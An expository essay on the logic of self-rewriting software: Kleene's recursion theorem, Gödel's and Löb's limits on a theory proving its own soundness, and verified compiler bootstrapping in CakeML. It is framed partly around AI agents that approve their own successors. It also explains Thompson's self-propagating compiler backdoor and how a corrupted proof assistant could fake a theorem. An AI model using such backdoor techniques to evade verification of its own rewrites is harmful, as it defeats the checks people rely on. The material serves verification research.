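# Whether self-improving software needs reflection beyond first-order logic to reason about its own rewrites

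## What a program must know about itself to rewrite itself safely

Self-rewriting software produces or chooses its own replacement. Replacing all or part of a program is a rewrite, and the program that runs afterwards is the successor. Engineers have built compilers, which translate source code into machine code, this way for decades, using an earlier version of a compiler to compile the source of the next. Researchers in artificial intelligence have studied a more ambitious design, an agent that replaces its own code whenever it finds a proof that the new code will serve its goals better. In both cases some procedure, here called the gate, has to accept or reject the proposed successor. A rewrite counts as safe here if the successor meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do.

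Researchers disagree about how much logic a safe rewrite requires. Some point to compilers. If a compiler is proved to preserve the behaviour of every program it translates, it can translate its own source and the guarantee carries over to the new version, even though the compiler never reasons about itself. Others point to agents that act on proofs. Such an agent must approve a successor that will also act on proofs, so it has to establish in advance that the successor's proofs will lead to true conclusions. Theorems by Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb limit what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs. People in this debate often confuse four things: the order of a logic, the strength of a theory, self-reference, and a program's reliance on its own proofs.

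### A program that contains its own text

A program is text, and other programs can process it like any other text, as when an editor displays it or a compiler translates it. A program that counts characters can count those in its own source if someone gives it the file. Putting a program's description inside the program itself seems harder, because the text would apparently have to include a copy of itself, which would include another copy, and so on without end.

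The logician Stephen Kleene showed in 1938 how to avoid the regress. Keller (2010), in *The Recursion Theorem*, informally states his result as saying that a program can have access to its own code. One line of Python can demonstrate this.

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The first statement stores, under the name s, a template for the whole program, with a hole (marked %r) for a quoted copy of something. The second statement fills the hole with s itself, turns the doubled percent sign into a single one, and prints the result. The output matches the program character for character. There is no regress because s holds only the template and the program rebuilds the rest. A second set of lecture notes, also called *The Recursion Theorem*, gives the same trick in English: "Print out two copies of the following, the second one in quotes:", followed by that same sentence in quotation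 marks. Following these instructions reproduces them. A program that has rebuilt its text this way can also measure, compile or edit it.

The general theorem applies to any computable procedure f that takes a program text x and data y. For every such f, there is a program n that does on any y exactly what f does on n and y. In symbols, φₙ(y) ≃ f(n, y), where φₙ is the function that program n computes and ≃ means that both sides give the same answer or both run forever. A programmer can therefore write a program as though it received its own text as an extra input, and a mechanical construction supplies that text. The self-printing program is the case f(x, y) = x.

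Another form of Kleene's theorem applies directly to rewriting. Let f now be any procedure that always finishes and turns programs into programs, such as an optimiser. Then some program n computes the same function as f(n), its rewritten version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* gives a short proof. For each program x, let b(x) be the program that, on data y, first runs x on x's own text, then runs the output as a program on y. We can write b(x) by pasting x into a fixed template, so b(x) exists even if x never finishes. Let k be a program that computes f(b(x)) from x, and let n be b(k). On data y, n runs k on k's own text, obtains f(b(k)), which is f(n), and runs f(n) on y. So n and f(n) behave alike, though their texts may differ. Therefore no optimiser that always finishes, even a faulty one, changes the behaviour of every program.

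The proof requires only that a programming language have a numbering of its programs and a way to insert an input into a program's text. It uses no axioms about truth or provability, and no special logic.

A program can have its own text, however, without knowing what the text does. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioral property, unless all programs have the property or none do. These properties include the ones that matter most to a gate, such as whether a program always returns an answer or computes addition correctly. A gate therefore cannot return the right verdict on every possible successor.

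The program can instead require whoever proposes a rewrite to supply a proof along with the code, which the gate then runs through a proof checker. A program can always determine whether a text is a valid proof in a fixed formal system, because a formal system, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* defines it, has axioms and rules that a machine can recognise. Requiring a proof makes the choice of logic matter, and it excludes successors that lack one, including some good ones.

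### The order of a logic and the strength of a theory

In first-order logic the quantifiers "for all" and "there is" range over individual objects, such as numbers. A first-order sentence about numbers is

∀x ∃y (y > x),

or "for every number there is a larger one". Higher-order logic also has quantifiers that range over properties and functions of those objects. The principle of induction is a natural example:

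∀P [ (P(0) ∧ ∀x (P(x) → P(x+1))) → ∀x P(x) ].

By induction, any property that holds of 0 and passes from each number to the next holds of every number. Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order theory of the whole numbers, cannot quantify over properties, so it has a separate induction axiom for each formula of its language. There are infinitely many of these axioms, but a machine can recognise each one by its form.

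Strength is a separate property, which concerns how much a theory proves. Logicians often compare the strength of two theories by asking whether one can prove the other consistent. By this measure, a first-order theory can be stronger than a higher-order one. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is a first-order theory whose variables range over sets, and it proves the consistency of the higher-order logic that the proof assistants HOL4, HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL implement. The proof starts with the infinite set of whole numbers, which exists by the axioms of ZFC, then forms the set of all its subsets, the set of all subsets of that, and so on, until there is a set for each type of object in higher-order logic. Under this interpretation, the axioms of higher-order logic are true and its rules preserve truth, so no contradiction can follow. ZFC is stronger because its axioms imply that more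 sets exist, and it can quantify over sets where higher-order logic quantifies over properties.

First-order PA is as strong as ZFC without the axiom of infinity, and second-order arithmetic is as strong as ZFC without the power-set axiom, which provides the set of all subsets of a given set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents second-order arithmetic in a first-order language with two sorts of variable, one for numbers and one for properties, so a theory's order depends partly on how it is written.

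This leaves out meaning, where higher-order logic does have an advantage. If P in the induction sentence ranges over absolutely all properties, then that sentence, with a few basic axioms, describes the whole numbers and nothing else, which no first-order theory can do. But this helps a gate little, because a gate checks proofs, and proofs in a higher-order system follow a fixed list of axioms and rules just as first-order proofs do.

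### How arithmetic describes proofs

A theory can't prove anything about proofs unless its language can refer to them. Gödel solved this by turning texts into numbers. In a toy version, let the digit 1 stand for the symbol 0, 2 for the equals sign, 3 for "not", and 4 and 5 for the brackets. The sentence 0=0 then becomes 121, and ¬(0=0) becomes 341215. A proof is a finite list of sentences, so it also becomes a single number if we use another digit to mark the line breaks. Checking that one line follows from two earlier lines then means comparing blocks of digits, which is arithmetic.

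Take a theory T with axioms that a machine can recognise. Whether the number n codes a proof in T of the sentence with code m is then something a program can compute, and even weak theories of arithmetic can express this relation and settle each case correctly. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* builds the other notions from it:

- Prov_T(φ), the provability predicate, is the formula "there is a number that codes a proof of φ in T".
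- Con(T) is the negation of Prov_T(¬(0=0)). Its meaning is that no number codes a proof in T of that absurd sentence, or in other words that T is consistent.

Both are ordinary first-order formulas about whole numbers. Talk about proofs does not require a higher-order language.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T does not prove Con(T) if T is consistent, has axioms that a machine can recognise and contains enough arithmetic. The standard proofs need only roughly primitive recursive arithmetic, a system weaker than PA. Changing the order of the logic does not remove this limit, because the theorem applies both to first-order ZFC and to the higher-order system Gödel first worked with, a variant of the type theory in *Principia Mathematica*.

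The theorem allows one theory to prove another's consistency. For example, ZFC proves Con(PA). If ZFC is consistent, neither it nor any weaker theory proves Con(ZFC). Adding Con(ZFC) to ZFC as an axiom gives a theory that proves it in one line but, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. A proof of Con(T) inside T would be poor evidence, as *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence. For the same reason, showing that even one sentence has no proof in T shows that T is consistent. A consistent T therefore cannot prove of any sentence that it is unprovable in T, so a program searching for a proof in T cannot prove in T that the search will fail.

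A gate also needs its theory to be sound, meaning that everything the theory proves is true. A consistent theory can be unsound. Suppose we add the axiom ¬Con(PA) to PA. The enlarged theory is consistent if PA is, since a contradiction in it would yield a proof of Con(PA) in PA, which Gödel's theorem rules out. But the new axiom is false. The enlarged theory therefore proves that a program searching through all proofs in PA for a contradiction, and stopping when it finds one, will eventually stop, when it actually runs forever. A gate that accepted proofs in the enlarged theory would accept this program as certain to finish, and checking the theory for contradictions would not reveal the mistake.

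### Two things called reflection

Programmers and logicians use the word "reflection" for different things. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) defines computational reflection as a system's ability to inspect and modify itself. In the experimental language Black, for instance, the interpreter's rule for applying functions to arguments is stored as an ordinary value, so a running program can overwrite it. Such languages were hard to reason about. The computer scientist Mitchell Wand showed that in one setting of this kind, a programmer can safely replace one expression with another only if the two are identical apart from the names of their variables.

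Amin's remedy is to require a proof that each change to the interpreter is a conservative extension, so everything expressible before the change keeps its old meaning. The small trusted core of the proof assistant Lean checks the proof. The prototype accepts a change that makes a number in front of other numbers multiply them, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24 while (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists. The proofs concern the interpreter's behaviour and do not have to establish that Lean's own proofs are true.

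In logic, a reflection principle asserts that what a theory proves is true, in the form "if Prov_T(φ) then φ". Unlike reflection in programming, it doesn't involve a program inspecting or modifying itself. Con(T), the statement that T is consistent, amounts to the instance where φ is the false sentence ¬(0=0). Löb's theorem extends Gödel's result to the other instances by showing that T proves "if Prov_T(φ) then φ" only when it already proves φ. Both senses of reflection appear in Amin's five-page paper, whose closing list of open questions includes the "proof theory of iterated reflection", a topic in logic.

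Either kind of reflection can occur without the other. Programs in Black changed their own interpreter without using a theory of proofs, and a logician can add a reflection principle to PA without running a program. Both kinds occur in a program that accepts changes to itself based on proofs and whose successor will do the same.

Assessing a proposed rewrite therefore requires knowing what the proof must establish, which theory it uses, and who relies on it. The proof may need to show only that the successor behaves as its predecessor did, or that everything the successor will ever prove is true. The choice of theory matters whatever the order of its logic. An engineer outside the system may use any mathematics the engineer accepts, and so can prove Con(PA) in ZFC, but a program that accepts only proofs in PA will never find a proof of Con(PA) that it accepts.

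## How a compiler compiles itself, and how the result is proved correct

Bootstrapping a compiler means writing it in the language it compiles and building each version with the previous one. Myreen (2018), in *Verified compilers*, lists the usual ways to get the first compiler. Developers can write an interpreter or a compiler for the new language in an existing language, write the new compiler using only features that an existing compiler already handles, or translate its source into machine code by hand.

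### From the old compiler to the new one

Suppose some developers have a working compiler in machine code, C₀, and write a new source text S. It describes the old compiler with one more optimisation, which makes compiled programs run faster. Bootstrapping then takes three runs:

1. C₀ compiles S and outputs C₁. C₁ applies the new optimisation to any program it compiles, but C₀ did not apply it to C₁, so C₁ itself is slow.
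2. C₁ compiles S and outputs C₂. C₂ turns source into machine code exactly as C₁ does, but its own machine code has the optimisation.
3. C₂ compiles S and outputs C₃. The developers check that C₃ matches C₂ byte for byte.

The table uses invented figures. C₀ takes 100 seconds to compile S, the optimisation increases the work of compiling by a fifth, and an optimised program runs in half the time.

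| Run | Compiler | Method it applies | Its own machine code | Time to compile S | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C₀ | old | unoptimised | 100 s | C₁ |
| 2 | C₁ | new | unoptimised | 120 s | C₂ |
| 3 | C₂ | new | optimised | 60 s | C₃, identical to C₂ |

Compiling gets slower before it gets faster, because C₁ does the extra work in unoptimised code. A fourth run would again take 60 seconds and output the same bytes, so any further gain requires new source code.

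The check works because C₁ and C₂ are both translations of S. If both are correct, and S describes a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input, then C₁ and C₂ turn any source text into the same machine code. Given S, C₁ outputs C₂ and C₂ outputs C₃, so C₂ and C₃ must match. The standard build of GCC, a widely used C compiler, includes this comparison.

A mismatch may mean that C₀ mistranslated part of S, or only that the compiler writes the current time into its output. A match is weak evidence of correctness. If S mistranslates division by 7 but never divides by 7 itself, C₂ and C₃ will match, and both will mistranslate programs that do.

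Testing finds many such mistakes, but it can't show that none are left. Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah spent three years giving randomly generated C programs to compilers, and by 2011 they had reported more than 325 bugs. Myreen quotes their finding that every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. But they found no wrong-code bugs in the verified part of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, after about six years of processor time.

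### What the proof has to establish

A compiler has the property of semantic preservation if its output program always behaves as its input program does. Write Comp(s) = t when the compiler accepts the source program s and outputs t, and write ⟦p⟧(x) for what a program p does on input x. The property is then

∀s ∀t [ Comp(s) = t → ∀x ( ⟦t⟧(x) = ⟦s⟧(x) ) ].

A program's behavior includes what it prints and whether it ever stops. Proving this formula requires a precise model of the source language, which fixes the meaning of ⟦s⟧; a precise model of the processor, which fixes the meaning of ⟦t⟧; and a precise definition of the compiler's algorithm.

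Myreen proves the property for a toy compiler. Its source programs are sums of numbers and variables. Its target machine has numbered registers and can put a number into a register, copy one register to another, or add two registers. Variables are also numbered, and each is stored in the register with the same number. To compile a sum and leave the result in register n, the compiler outputs code that puts the left side in register n, code that puts the right side in register n+1, and an instruction that adds the two.

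Take the program "5 plus variable 0", where variable 0 has the value 7. With n = 1 the compiler outputs

r1 := 5;  r2 := r0;  r1 := r1 + r2

and register 1 ends up holding 12, as it should. With n = 0 it outputs

r0 := 5;  r1 := r0;  r0 := r0 + r1

and the answer is 10, because the first instruction has overwritten the variable. The theorem therefore carries a condition that n is greater than the number of every variable. Under that condition the correct result ends up in register n and all registers below n keep their contents.

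The proof depends on the last part of the theorem. It is by induction on the structure of the program, so for a sum it assumes that the theorem holds for the left and right sides and derives it for the whole. The code for the right side runs after the code for the left side, and the sum would be wrong if it changed register n. But the code for the right side starts at register n+1, so by the theorem it leaves register n alone.

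A proof by induction on a finished computation does not cover programs that run forever. To handle them, the developers of CakeML, a language with a verified compiler discussed below, added a counter to their models of the source language and the target machine. The counter drops by one at each function call, and the program halts with a timeout if it makes a call when the counter is at zero. A program that runs forever therefore times out for every starting value of the counter. The developers proved that the compiled program then also times out for every starting value, so it runs forever too.

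### One theorem for any number of rounds

Semantic preservation covers every program that the compiler accepts, including the compiler's own source if it is written in the language it compiles. In *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, Chlipala (2026) uses this to argue that such a compiler can compile itself any number of times and stay correct. Chlipala proposes compilers as a test case for AI systems that design their own successors, because compilers already take part in their own improvement and their correctness is clearly defined.

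The argument is by induction on the number of rounds. We call machine code a correct compiler if it satisfies the formula above, and we assume someone has proved that the source text S describes a correct compiler.

- *Start.* C₀ is a correct compiler.
- *Step.* Suppose Cₖ is a correct compiler and outputs Cₖ₊₁ when given S. By semantic preservation, with S in place of s, Cₖ₊₁ behaves as S does. S describes a correct compiler, so Cₖ₊₁ is a correct compiler.

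C₁, C₂ and all later versions are therefore correct. This step requires no new mathematics about programming languages, because a compiler's correctness depends only on its output for each input, and semantic preservation guarantees that compiling it does not change those outputs.

The source may change between rounds, as long as each new version still describes a correct compiler. A behaviour-preserving transformation of the old source meets this condition automatically. If a developer edits the source by hand, as in the example with the new optimisation, the old theorem guarantees only a faithful translation of the edited source, including any mistakes in it. Someone then has to prove the edited compiler correct before the induction can continue.

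The people who install the new version use the theorem, after a proof assistant outside the compiler has checked it. They also carry out the induction over rounds, in whatever mathematics they accept. The compiler never uses the theorem. It contains no axioms or proof checker, and it would output the same bytes if nobody had proved anything about it. Its successor will also translate programs without proving anything, so Gödel's and Löb's theorems do not obstruct this kind of rewrite.

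Few verified compilers have compiled themselves, and the best known, CompCert, cannot. It compiles C, but its developers wrote it in the language of Rocq (formerly Coq), the proof assistant they used to prove it correct. Its correctness theorem therefore doesn't cover its own source, and an unverified compiler has to turn that source into machine code. Chlipala's project Fiat Cryptography has a similar limitation, because the part of Rocq's language that it compiles is too small to write the compiler in.

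Neither limitation is due to logic. Rocq's logic is higher-order, and its users have proved semantic preservation in it. To remove the limitations, CompCert's developers would need to write the compiler in C and prove that the C code implements the algorithm they verified.

### How CakeML compiled itself inside a proof assistant

The induction must start from a correct compiler, and an ordinary C₀ comes without a proof of correctness. The developers of CakeML, a programming language modelled on Standard ML, avoided this problem by doing without C₀. Kumar (2016), in *Self-compilation and self-verification*, describes how the CakeML compiler compiled itself within the proof assistant HOL4.

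The developers first defined the compiler as a mathematical function, here called `compile`, in HOL4's higher-order logic. They proved that the code it produces for any program behaves as that program does. At this stage, `compile` is a mathematical object, like the function that squares a number, and has no program text to run.

A tool by Myreen and Scott Owens then translated the function into a CakeML program. The tool reads the equations that define a function, writes CakeML code with the same structure, and proves a theorem, called a certificate, that the code computes the function. For example, the function map applies another function to each item of a list. Its certificate guarantees that the CakeML code, given the CakeML representations of a function f and a list l, stops and returns the CakeML representation of the list that map gives for f and l. HOL4 checks each certificate, so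 nobody has to trust the translation tool. The compiler's translation came to 247 declarations of functions and data types.

HOL4 can also calculate. It repeatedly replaces an expression with an equal one, using the equations that define the functions in it, until nothing is left to simplify. Given the function that measures the length of a list, it can derive

map length [[1; 1]; [2]; []] = [2; 1; 0]

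as a theorem. The developers used the same procedure to apply compile to the CakeML text of the compiler. This produced a theorem with a complete list of low-level instructions on its right-hand side. With src for the compiler's CakeML text and code for that list, they now had three theorems:

- Correctness: for every program p, compile(p) behaves as p does.
- Certificate: src computes the function compile.
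- Bootstrapping: compile(src) = code.

Substituting `src` for `p` in the correctness theorem shows that `compile(src)` behaves as `src` does. The bootstrapping theorem shows that `compile(src)` equals `code`, and the certificate shows that `src` computes `compile`. Therefore `code` also computes `compile`, which means the verified algorithm exists as verified low-level code.

In the earlier example, C₁ was slow because the old compiler had produced it. Here HOL4 applied the new algorithm directly to the new source, without using an earlier compiler, so the output corresponds to C₂.

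The only self-reference here is that the text src is one of the values the variable p can take. This is harmless, because none of the theorems mentions proofs or provability. Myreen (2019) uses "reflection" to mean turning a function in the logic into program text. This is not a reflection principle, because it assumes nothing about whether what HOL4 proves is true.

Kumar gives three requirements for repeating the method with another compiler. Someone must have verified the compilation algorithm, the compiler must be written in its own source language or in something that can be translated into it, and the proof assistant must be able to run the algorithm by rewriting equations. CompCert meets the first requirement but not the second.

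Before CakeML, researchers in the Verifix project had also bootstrapped a verified compiler, but they finished by reviewing the output by hand because they thought it risky to trust a run inside a proof assistant. Kumar trusts calculation inside the logic far more than an outside run followed by human review, and suggests that proof assistants at the time of Verifix may have been unable to run large programs efficiently while still checking every step. In HOL4, the proof assistant used for CakeML, every step of a calculation passes through a kernel of about a thousand lines, which is the only part of the system that can create a theorem.

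### From instructions to a finished program

The first verified CakeML compiler produced instructions for an idealised machine, which real processors can't run directly. The developers also wanted people to be able to use it interactively, so they built a program that reads a declaration, compiles it, runs it, prints the result and waits for the next one. They used the method above for the parser, the type checker and the main part of the compiler, which together came to 428 generated declarations. They verified the rest at the level of machine code, by a more laborious method. The rest includes the code that recycles unused memory, the arithmetic for very large whole numbers and a small compiler from the idealised machine's instructions to those of x86-64 processors.

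The final theorem is about one particular list of bytes. If an x86-64 processor has these bytes in memory and starts in a suitable state, then unless the program runs out of memory, it prints exactly what the definition of CakeML specifies for the user's input, and stops or runs forever as that definition requires. The definitions, proofs and tools came to roughly 100,000 lines, not counting HOL4's own libraries. Myreen estimates that the work took four people two years.

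*The verified CakeML compiler backend* (Tan, Myreen and colleagues, 2019) describes a second version that resembles ordinary compilers more closely. It translates programs through 12 intermediate languages and produces machine code for five processor families. During bootstrapping, translating the compiler into CakeML code took about 9 hours, and calculating the result inside the logic took another 24 to 30 hours. The calculation is slow because HOL4 has to derive each step as a theorem. The slowest phase encoded individual machine instructions as bytes.

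One part of the compiler, which assigns values to registers, was too slow to run this way. A processor has only a few registers, so the compiler has to decide which values can share one without overwriting each other. Finding a good arrangement takes a long search, but checking a proposed one is easy. Tan and colleagues ran the search outside the logic and had the compiler check the answer inside it. The checker accepts only arrangements that don't mix up values, so the final theorem holds even if the outside program is unreliable. They had obtained that program from the CakeML translation of their own compiler, but the proof doesn't rely on this.

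Sewell, Myreen and colleagues (2023), in *Cakes That Bake Cakes*, extended CakeML so that a running program can compile and run new code. By June 2026 the CakeML compiler used 8 intermediate languages and produced code for 6 processor architectures, and the project offered the bootstrapped compiler for download. According to the CakeML installation instructions, bootstrapping inside the logic takes several hours and may need at least 64 gigabytes of memory.

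Other projects build on CakeML. Its website lists verified compilers for a Haskell-like language, a systems programming language and a language for describing how several programs communicate, along with Candle, a verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light. In 2025 researchers were working on a verified translation into CakeML from Dafny, a language for writing programs together with their proofs. A verified compiler for the language Scheme, also built on CakeML, followed in 2026.

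### What people still have to trust

A proof about machine code does not remove the need for trust. Kumar lists what remains for the interactive CakeML program:

- The proof assistant has to be right that the theorem holds, and someone has to copy the bytes out of the theorem correctly. HOL4 is itself a program that an unverified compiler translated.
- Something has to put the computer into the starting state that the theorem assumes. The developers used about 30 lines of C for this and compiled them with ordinary tools.
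- The processor and operating system have to behave as the model does. The model covers only some of the processor's instructions, treats memory as one simple sequence of cells, and takes for granted that reading and writing characters works.

Here, users no longer have to trust the compiler and its supporting runtime code. Most users of verified software have to trust both, since a proof about source code is worth little if the compiler mistranslates the code.

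Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in his 1984 Turing Award lecture why trustworthy source code isn't enough. Suppose an attacker wants to add a secret entrance to a program that checks passwords. The attacker first changes the compiler's source so that the compiler adds the entrance whenever it compiles that program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice, so the attacker makes a second change, which has the compiler add both changes whenever it compiles its own source. The attacker then compiles this version, installs it everywhere, and restores the original source.

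From then on, the sources of the password program and the compiler are both clean. But each time someone compiles the compiler source with the installed compiler, the result contains both changes. The trick relies on the kind of self-reproduction described in the previous section, because the hidden code has to insert a copy of itself. The byte-for-byte check does not detect the hidden code, because C₂ and C₃ both contain it and so they match.

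Proving the compiler's source correct doesn't help either, because that source has nothing wrong with it. CakeML's final theorem is about the bytes the processor executes. If those bytes added a backdoor to a user's program, the compiled program would behave differently from its source and the theorem would be false. CakeML's bootstrapping method also prevents Thompson's hidden code from spreading, because no installed compiler translates the new one.

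An attacker would have to corrupt the proof assistant instead, which is harder than Thompson's attack but still possible. Kumar describes how a corrupted HOL4 could detect when it is calculating the CakeML compiler and produce a false theorem, or could prove the correct theorem and then write different bytes to the file. A separate proof checker could catch the false theorem, and comparing the file with the theorem on another computer could catch the substitution. Checking the whole proof independently is hard in practice because the calculations produce enormous proofs, and Kumar judged that exporting them to another checker would need better tools.

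### What the specification leaves out

A proof can be valid and still fail to protect people, because the specification may permit things they don't want. For example, the formula for semantic preservation applies only when the compiler accepts a program, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. CakeML's final theorem also allows a program to run out of memory, because the definition of CakeML doesn't model limited memory. When Tan and colleagues limited the available memory to 10 megabytes, three of their 16 test programs ran out.

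The formula also places no requirement on speed. In the bootstrapping example, an optimisation that accidentally doubled the running time of every program would pass the same proof as one that halved it. Self-compilation is guaranteed to preserve only the properties that people have proved the compiler preserves.

Chlipala warns of two gaps that could let a correct compiler reveal secrets. One arises because semantic preservation allows the compiler to output any machine-code program that behaves as the source program does, and there are usually many. Compiler developers need this freedom, because every optimisation replaces one acceptable output with another.

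Suppose a company runs a compiler as an online service, and its customers want to keep their source code private. Your program contains two functions, which the compiler may place in either order. It puts the first function first if another customer's code contains the word "merger", and last otherwise. Your compiled program works correctly either way, but you can learn from the order whether the other customer's code contains that word. Both outputs satisfy the formula, because it concerns one source program at a time and doesn't restrict what else may influence the compiler's choice.

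A specification that demanded one exact output for each source program would close this gap, but it would also rule out new optimisations. Chlipala suggests that people instead define a range of acceptable methods, each of which gives a fixed output for each input and ignores everything secret. The system may choose any method from the range, but then has to keep to it. For the online service, the compiler could order functions by any rule that depends only on the customer's own program, so that everyone else's code would have no effect on the output.

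The other gap is that the time an output takes to arrive may reveal information even if the output itself doesn't. If the service answers more slowly when another customer's program is large, you can estimate the size of that program by timing your own requests. One possible remedy is to include running time in the specification and require that it not depend on secrets.

Comparing total running times may not be enough to rule out leaks. Chlipala gives the example of two runs that produce the same answer in the same time but write to memory on different schedules. A spy running a program on the same machine could detect the difference by checking memory for changes at intervals. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks exploited leaks of this general kind in real processors. Chlipala and colleagues have proved that some compilers don't introduce timing leaks into the programs they compile. Their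 method requires each run of the compiler to settle on one fixed behaviour, which can depend only on non-secret information.

With these warnings in mind, Chlipala challenges researchers to build a compiler that can compile itself, that searches for better programs using large amounts of parallel computing, and that comes with proofs covering whatever requirements turn out to matter beyond correct output. He considers search and parallelism necessary for large gains. He notes that earlier verified compilers search relatively little and rarely work in parallel.

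CakeML's treatment of registers suggests that an unverified program can search for improvements, as long as a verified check decides whether to accept them. Parallelism makes the gaps harder to close. If many processes search at once and the compiler keeps the first good result, its output can depend on which process finishes first. Developers could no longer expect two builds to match byte for byte, and other customers' work on the same machine could affect which result the compiler keeps.

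## How strong a logic the statements about a rewrite need

The correctness proofs for the CakeML and CompCert compilers use higher-order logics, but the theorems are about programs, inputs and outputs. These are all texts, and Gödel's coding turns texts into numbers, so first-order arithmetic can state the same theorems. It can also state nearly everything else a gate might need to check about a successor, including whether the gate's own theory is consistent. The difficulty is in proving some of these statements.

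### What each obligation looks like as a formula

Let Run(p, x, t, y) mean that program p, given input x, stops within t steps and outputs y. For any particular numbers, we can settle whether this is true by running p on x for t steps. We call a claim checkable if, like this one, a calculation of predictable length settles it for any particular numbers.

Obligations differ in the quantifiers that come before the checkable claim. We call a sentence ∀x ψ(x) universal if ψ is checkable; logicians call it Π₁. Such a sentence means that something never happens, and if it is false, a search through 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually find a counterexample. Several universal quantifiers in a row count as one, since a single number can code a list of numbers. A ∀∃ statement, or Π₂ sentence, has the form ∀x ∃y ψ(x, y). A search can't refute it in the same way, because showing that some x is a counterexample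 means ruling out every y.

| What someone has to prove | Sentence | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Programs p and q, which always stop, agree on every input | ∀x ∀t ∀y ∀z [ (Run(p,x,t,y) ∧ Run(q,x,t,z)) → y = z ] | universal |
| p never produces a forbidden output | ∀x ∀t ¬Bad(p,x,t) | universal |
| p stops on every input | ∀x ∃t ∃y Run(p,x,t,y) | ∀∃ |
| p and q, which may run forever, compute the same partial function | ∀x ∀y ∀t ∃u [ (Run(p,x,t,y) → Run(q,x,u,y)) ∧ (Run(q,x,t,y) → Run(p,x,u,y)) ] | ∀∃ |
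| A new proof checker accepts only what the old one could prove | ∀d ∀s ∃e [ New(d,s) → Old(e,s) ] | ∀∃ |
| T is consistent: Con(T) | ∀n ¬Proof(n, ¬(0=0)) | universal |
| If T proves the sentence φ, then φ | Prov_T(φ) → φ | depends on φ; universal if φ is |
| Everything T proves is true | ∀s [ Prov_T(s) → True(s) ] | not a sentence of T's language |

Bad(p, x, t) means that p, on input x, produces a forbidden output within its first t steps. New(d, s) means that the new checker accepts the text d as a proof of the sentence s, and Old(e, s) means that the old checker accepts the text e as a proof of s. Proof(n, s) means that n codes a proof of s in T.

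The induction in *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* relies on semantic preservation. For one source program and its compiled output, semantic preservation has the form in the first row of the table if the programs always stop, and the form in the fourth row if they may not. A compiler's correctness covers every source program it accepts, which adds one more universal quantifier but doesn't change the form.

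In the row for a single φ, suppose φ is the universal statement ∀x ψ(x). Then "If T proves φ, then φ" means that, for every n and x, either n does not code a proof of φ or ψ(x) holds, which is also a universal statement. If φ has more quantifiers, the whole sentence does too, but it is still a sentence of first-order arithmetic as long as φ is about numbers. Only the statement in the last row is not a sentence of first-order arithmetic, because it uses the word "true".

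### Two sentences of the same form

PA easily proves that a program computing x + x agrees on every input with one computing 2x. Now let p be a program that outputs 0 on every input, and let q be a program that outputs 1 if its input codes a proof of ¬(0=0) in T and 0 otherwise. Both programs always stop. They agree on every input exactly when T is consistent, so "p and q agree" restates Con(T). By Gödel's second theorem, if T is consistent, it cannot prove that p and q agree.

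Replacing q with the much faster p would be correct, but a gate that accepts only rewrites proved correct in T would have to reject it. The statement that p and q agree can be written in T's language, in the same form as the statement about x + x and 2x, but T cannot prove it. A higher-order language would help only if it came with new axioms, and the same construction would then give another pair of programs whose agreement the enlarged theory cannot prove.

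T comes close to proving that p and q agree. For any particular number n, it proves that q outputs 0 on n by reproducing the calculation. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, gives an argument that T also proves the general statement "for every n, T proves that n does not code a proof of a contradiction". The argument can be carried out inside T. If n does not code such a proof, a finite calculation shows this, so T proves it. If n does code one, T is inconsistent and so proves everything, including that n does not code one. But T can't conclude from this that no n codes a proof of a contradiction, since that would be Con(T).

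The same limit applies to a compiler that also checks proofs. In *Bootstrapping Compiler-Verifiers*, Carneiro (2018) considers a program that receives a specification, a candidate program and a proof in T that the candidate meets the specification. If the proof is valid, the program outputs the compiled candidate. Its correctness condition is that whatever it outputs meets the specification, which Carneiro classes as a Π₁ property. T cannot prove this condition. If a candidate outputs 1 and its specification requires 0, T can prove that the candidate fails. If T could also prove that accepted candidates never fail, it could prove that T contains no proof that this candidate meets its specification, and therefore that T is consistent.

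Carneiro gets around this by weakening the condition. A relative compiler-verifier guarantees only that, whenever it outputs a program, T proves that the program meets the specification. Proving this guarantee mostly means showing that the code checks proofs by the right rules and compiles faithfully. The weaker condition is that a proof exists for every program output, so it has the ∀∃ form. T can prove this condition even though it is more complex than Con(T) by the logician's measure.

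### What follows from consistency alone

Anyone who accepts Con(T) can accept every statement T proves of the form ∀x ψ(x), where ψ is checkable.

1. If φ were false, some number n would be a counterexample.
2. A finite calculation would show that ψ(n) is false. T can reproduce the calculation, so T would prove ¬ψ(n).
3. T proves φ, so it also proves ψ(n).
4. T would then be inconsistent. So if Con(T) holds, φ is true.

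The converse has a shorter proof. The equation 0 = 1 counts as a universal statement because we can put a quantifier that does nothing in front of it. Since 0 = 1 is false, anyone who accepts "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" can conclude that T does not prove 0 = 1, which is Con(T). Consistency and the reliability of T's universal theorems are therefore equivalent assumptions. According to *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023), a very weak theory of arithmetic proves this equivalence for claims that a computer can check quickly.

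Suppose a gate works in ZFC and accepts a proof that the successor never sends data to an address outside a fixed list. If ZFC is consistent and the machine behaves as the model assumes, the successor never will. This guarantee would hold even if some of ZFC's axioms about enormous infinite sets were false or meaningless.

A theory's consistency does not guarantee that the ∀∃ statements it proves are true. For example, PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent, but it proves the false statement that a search for a contradiction in PA will stop. To rely on T's proofs that programs stop, one has to assume that whenever T proves that a particular program stops on a particular input, the program does stop on that input.

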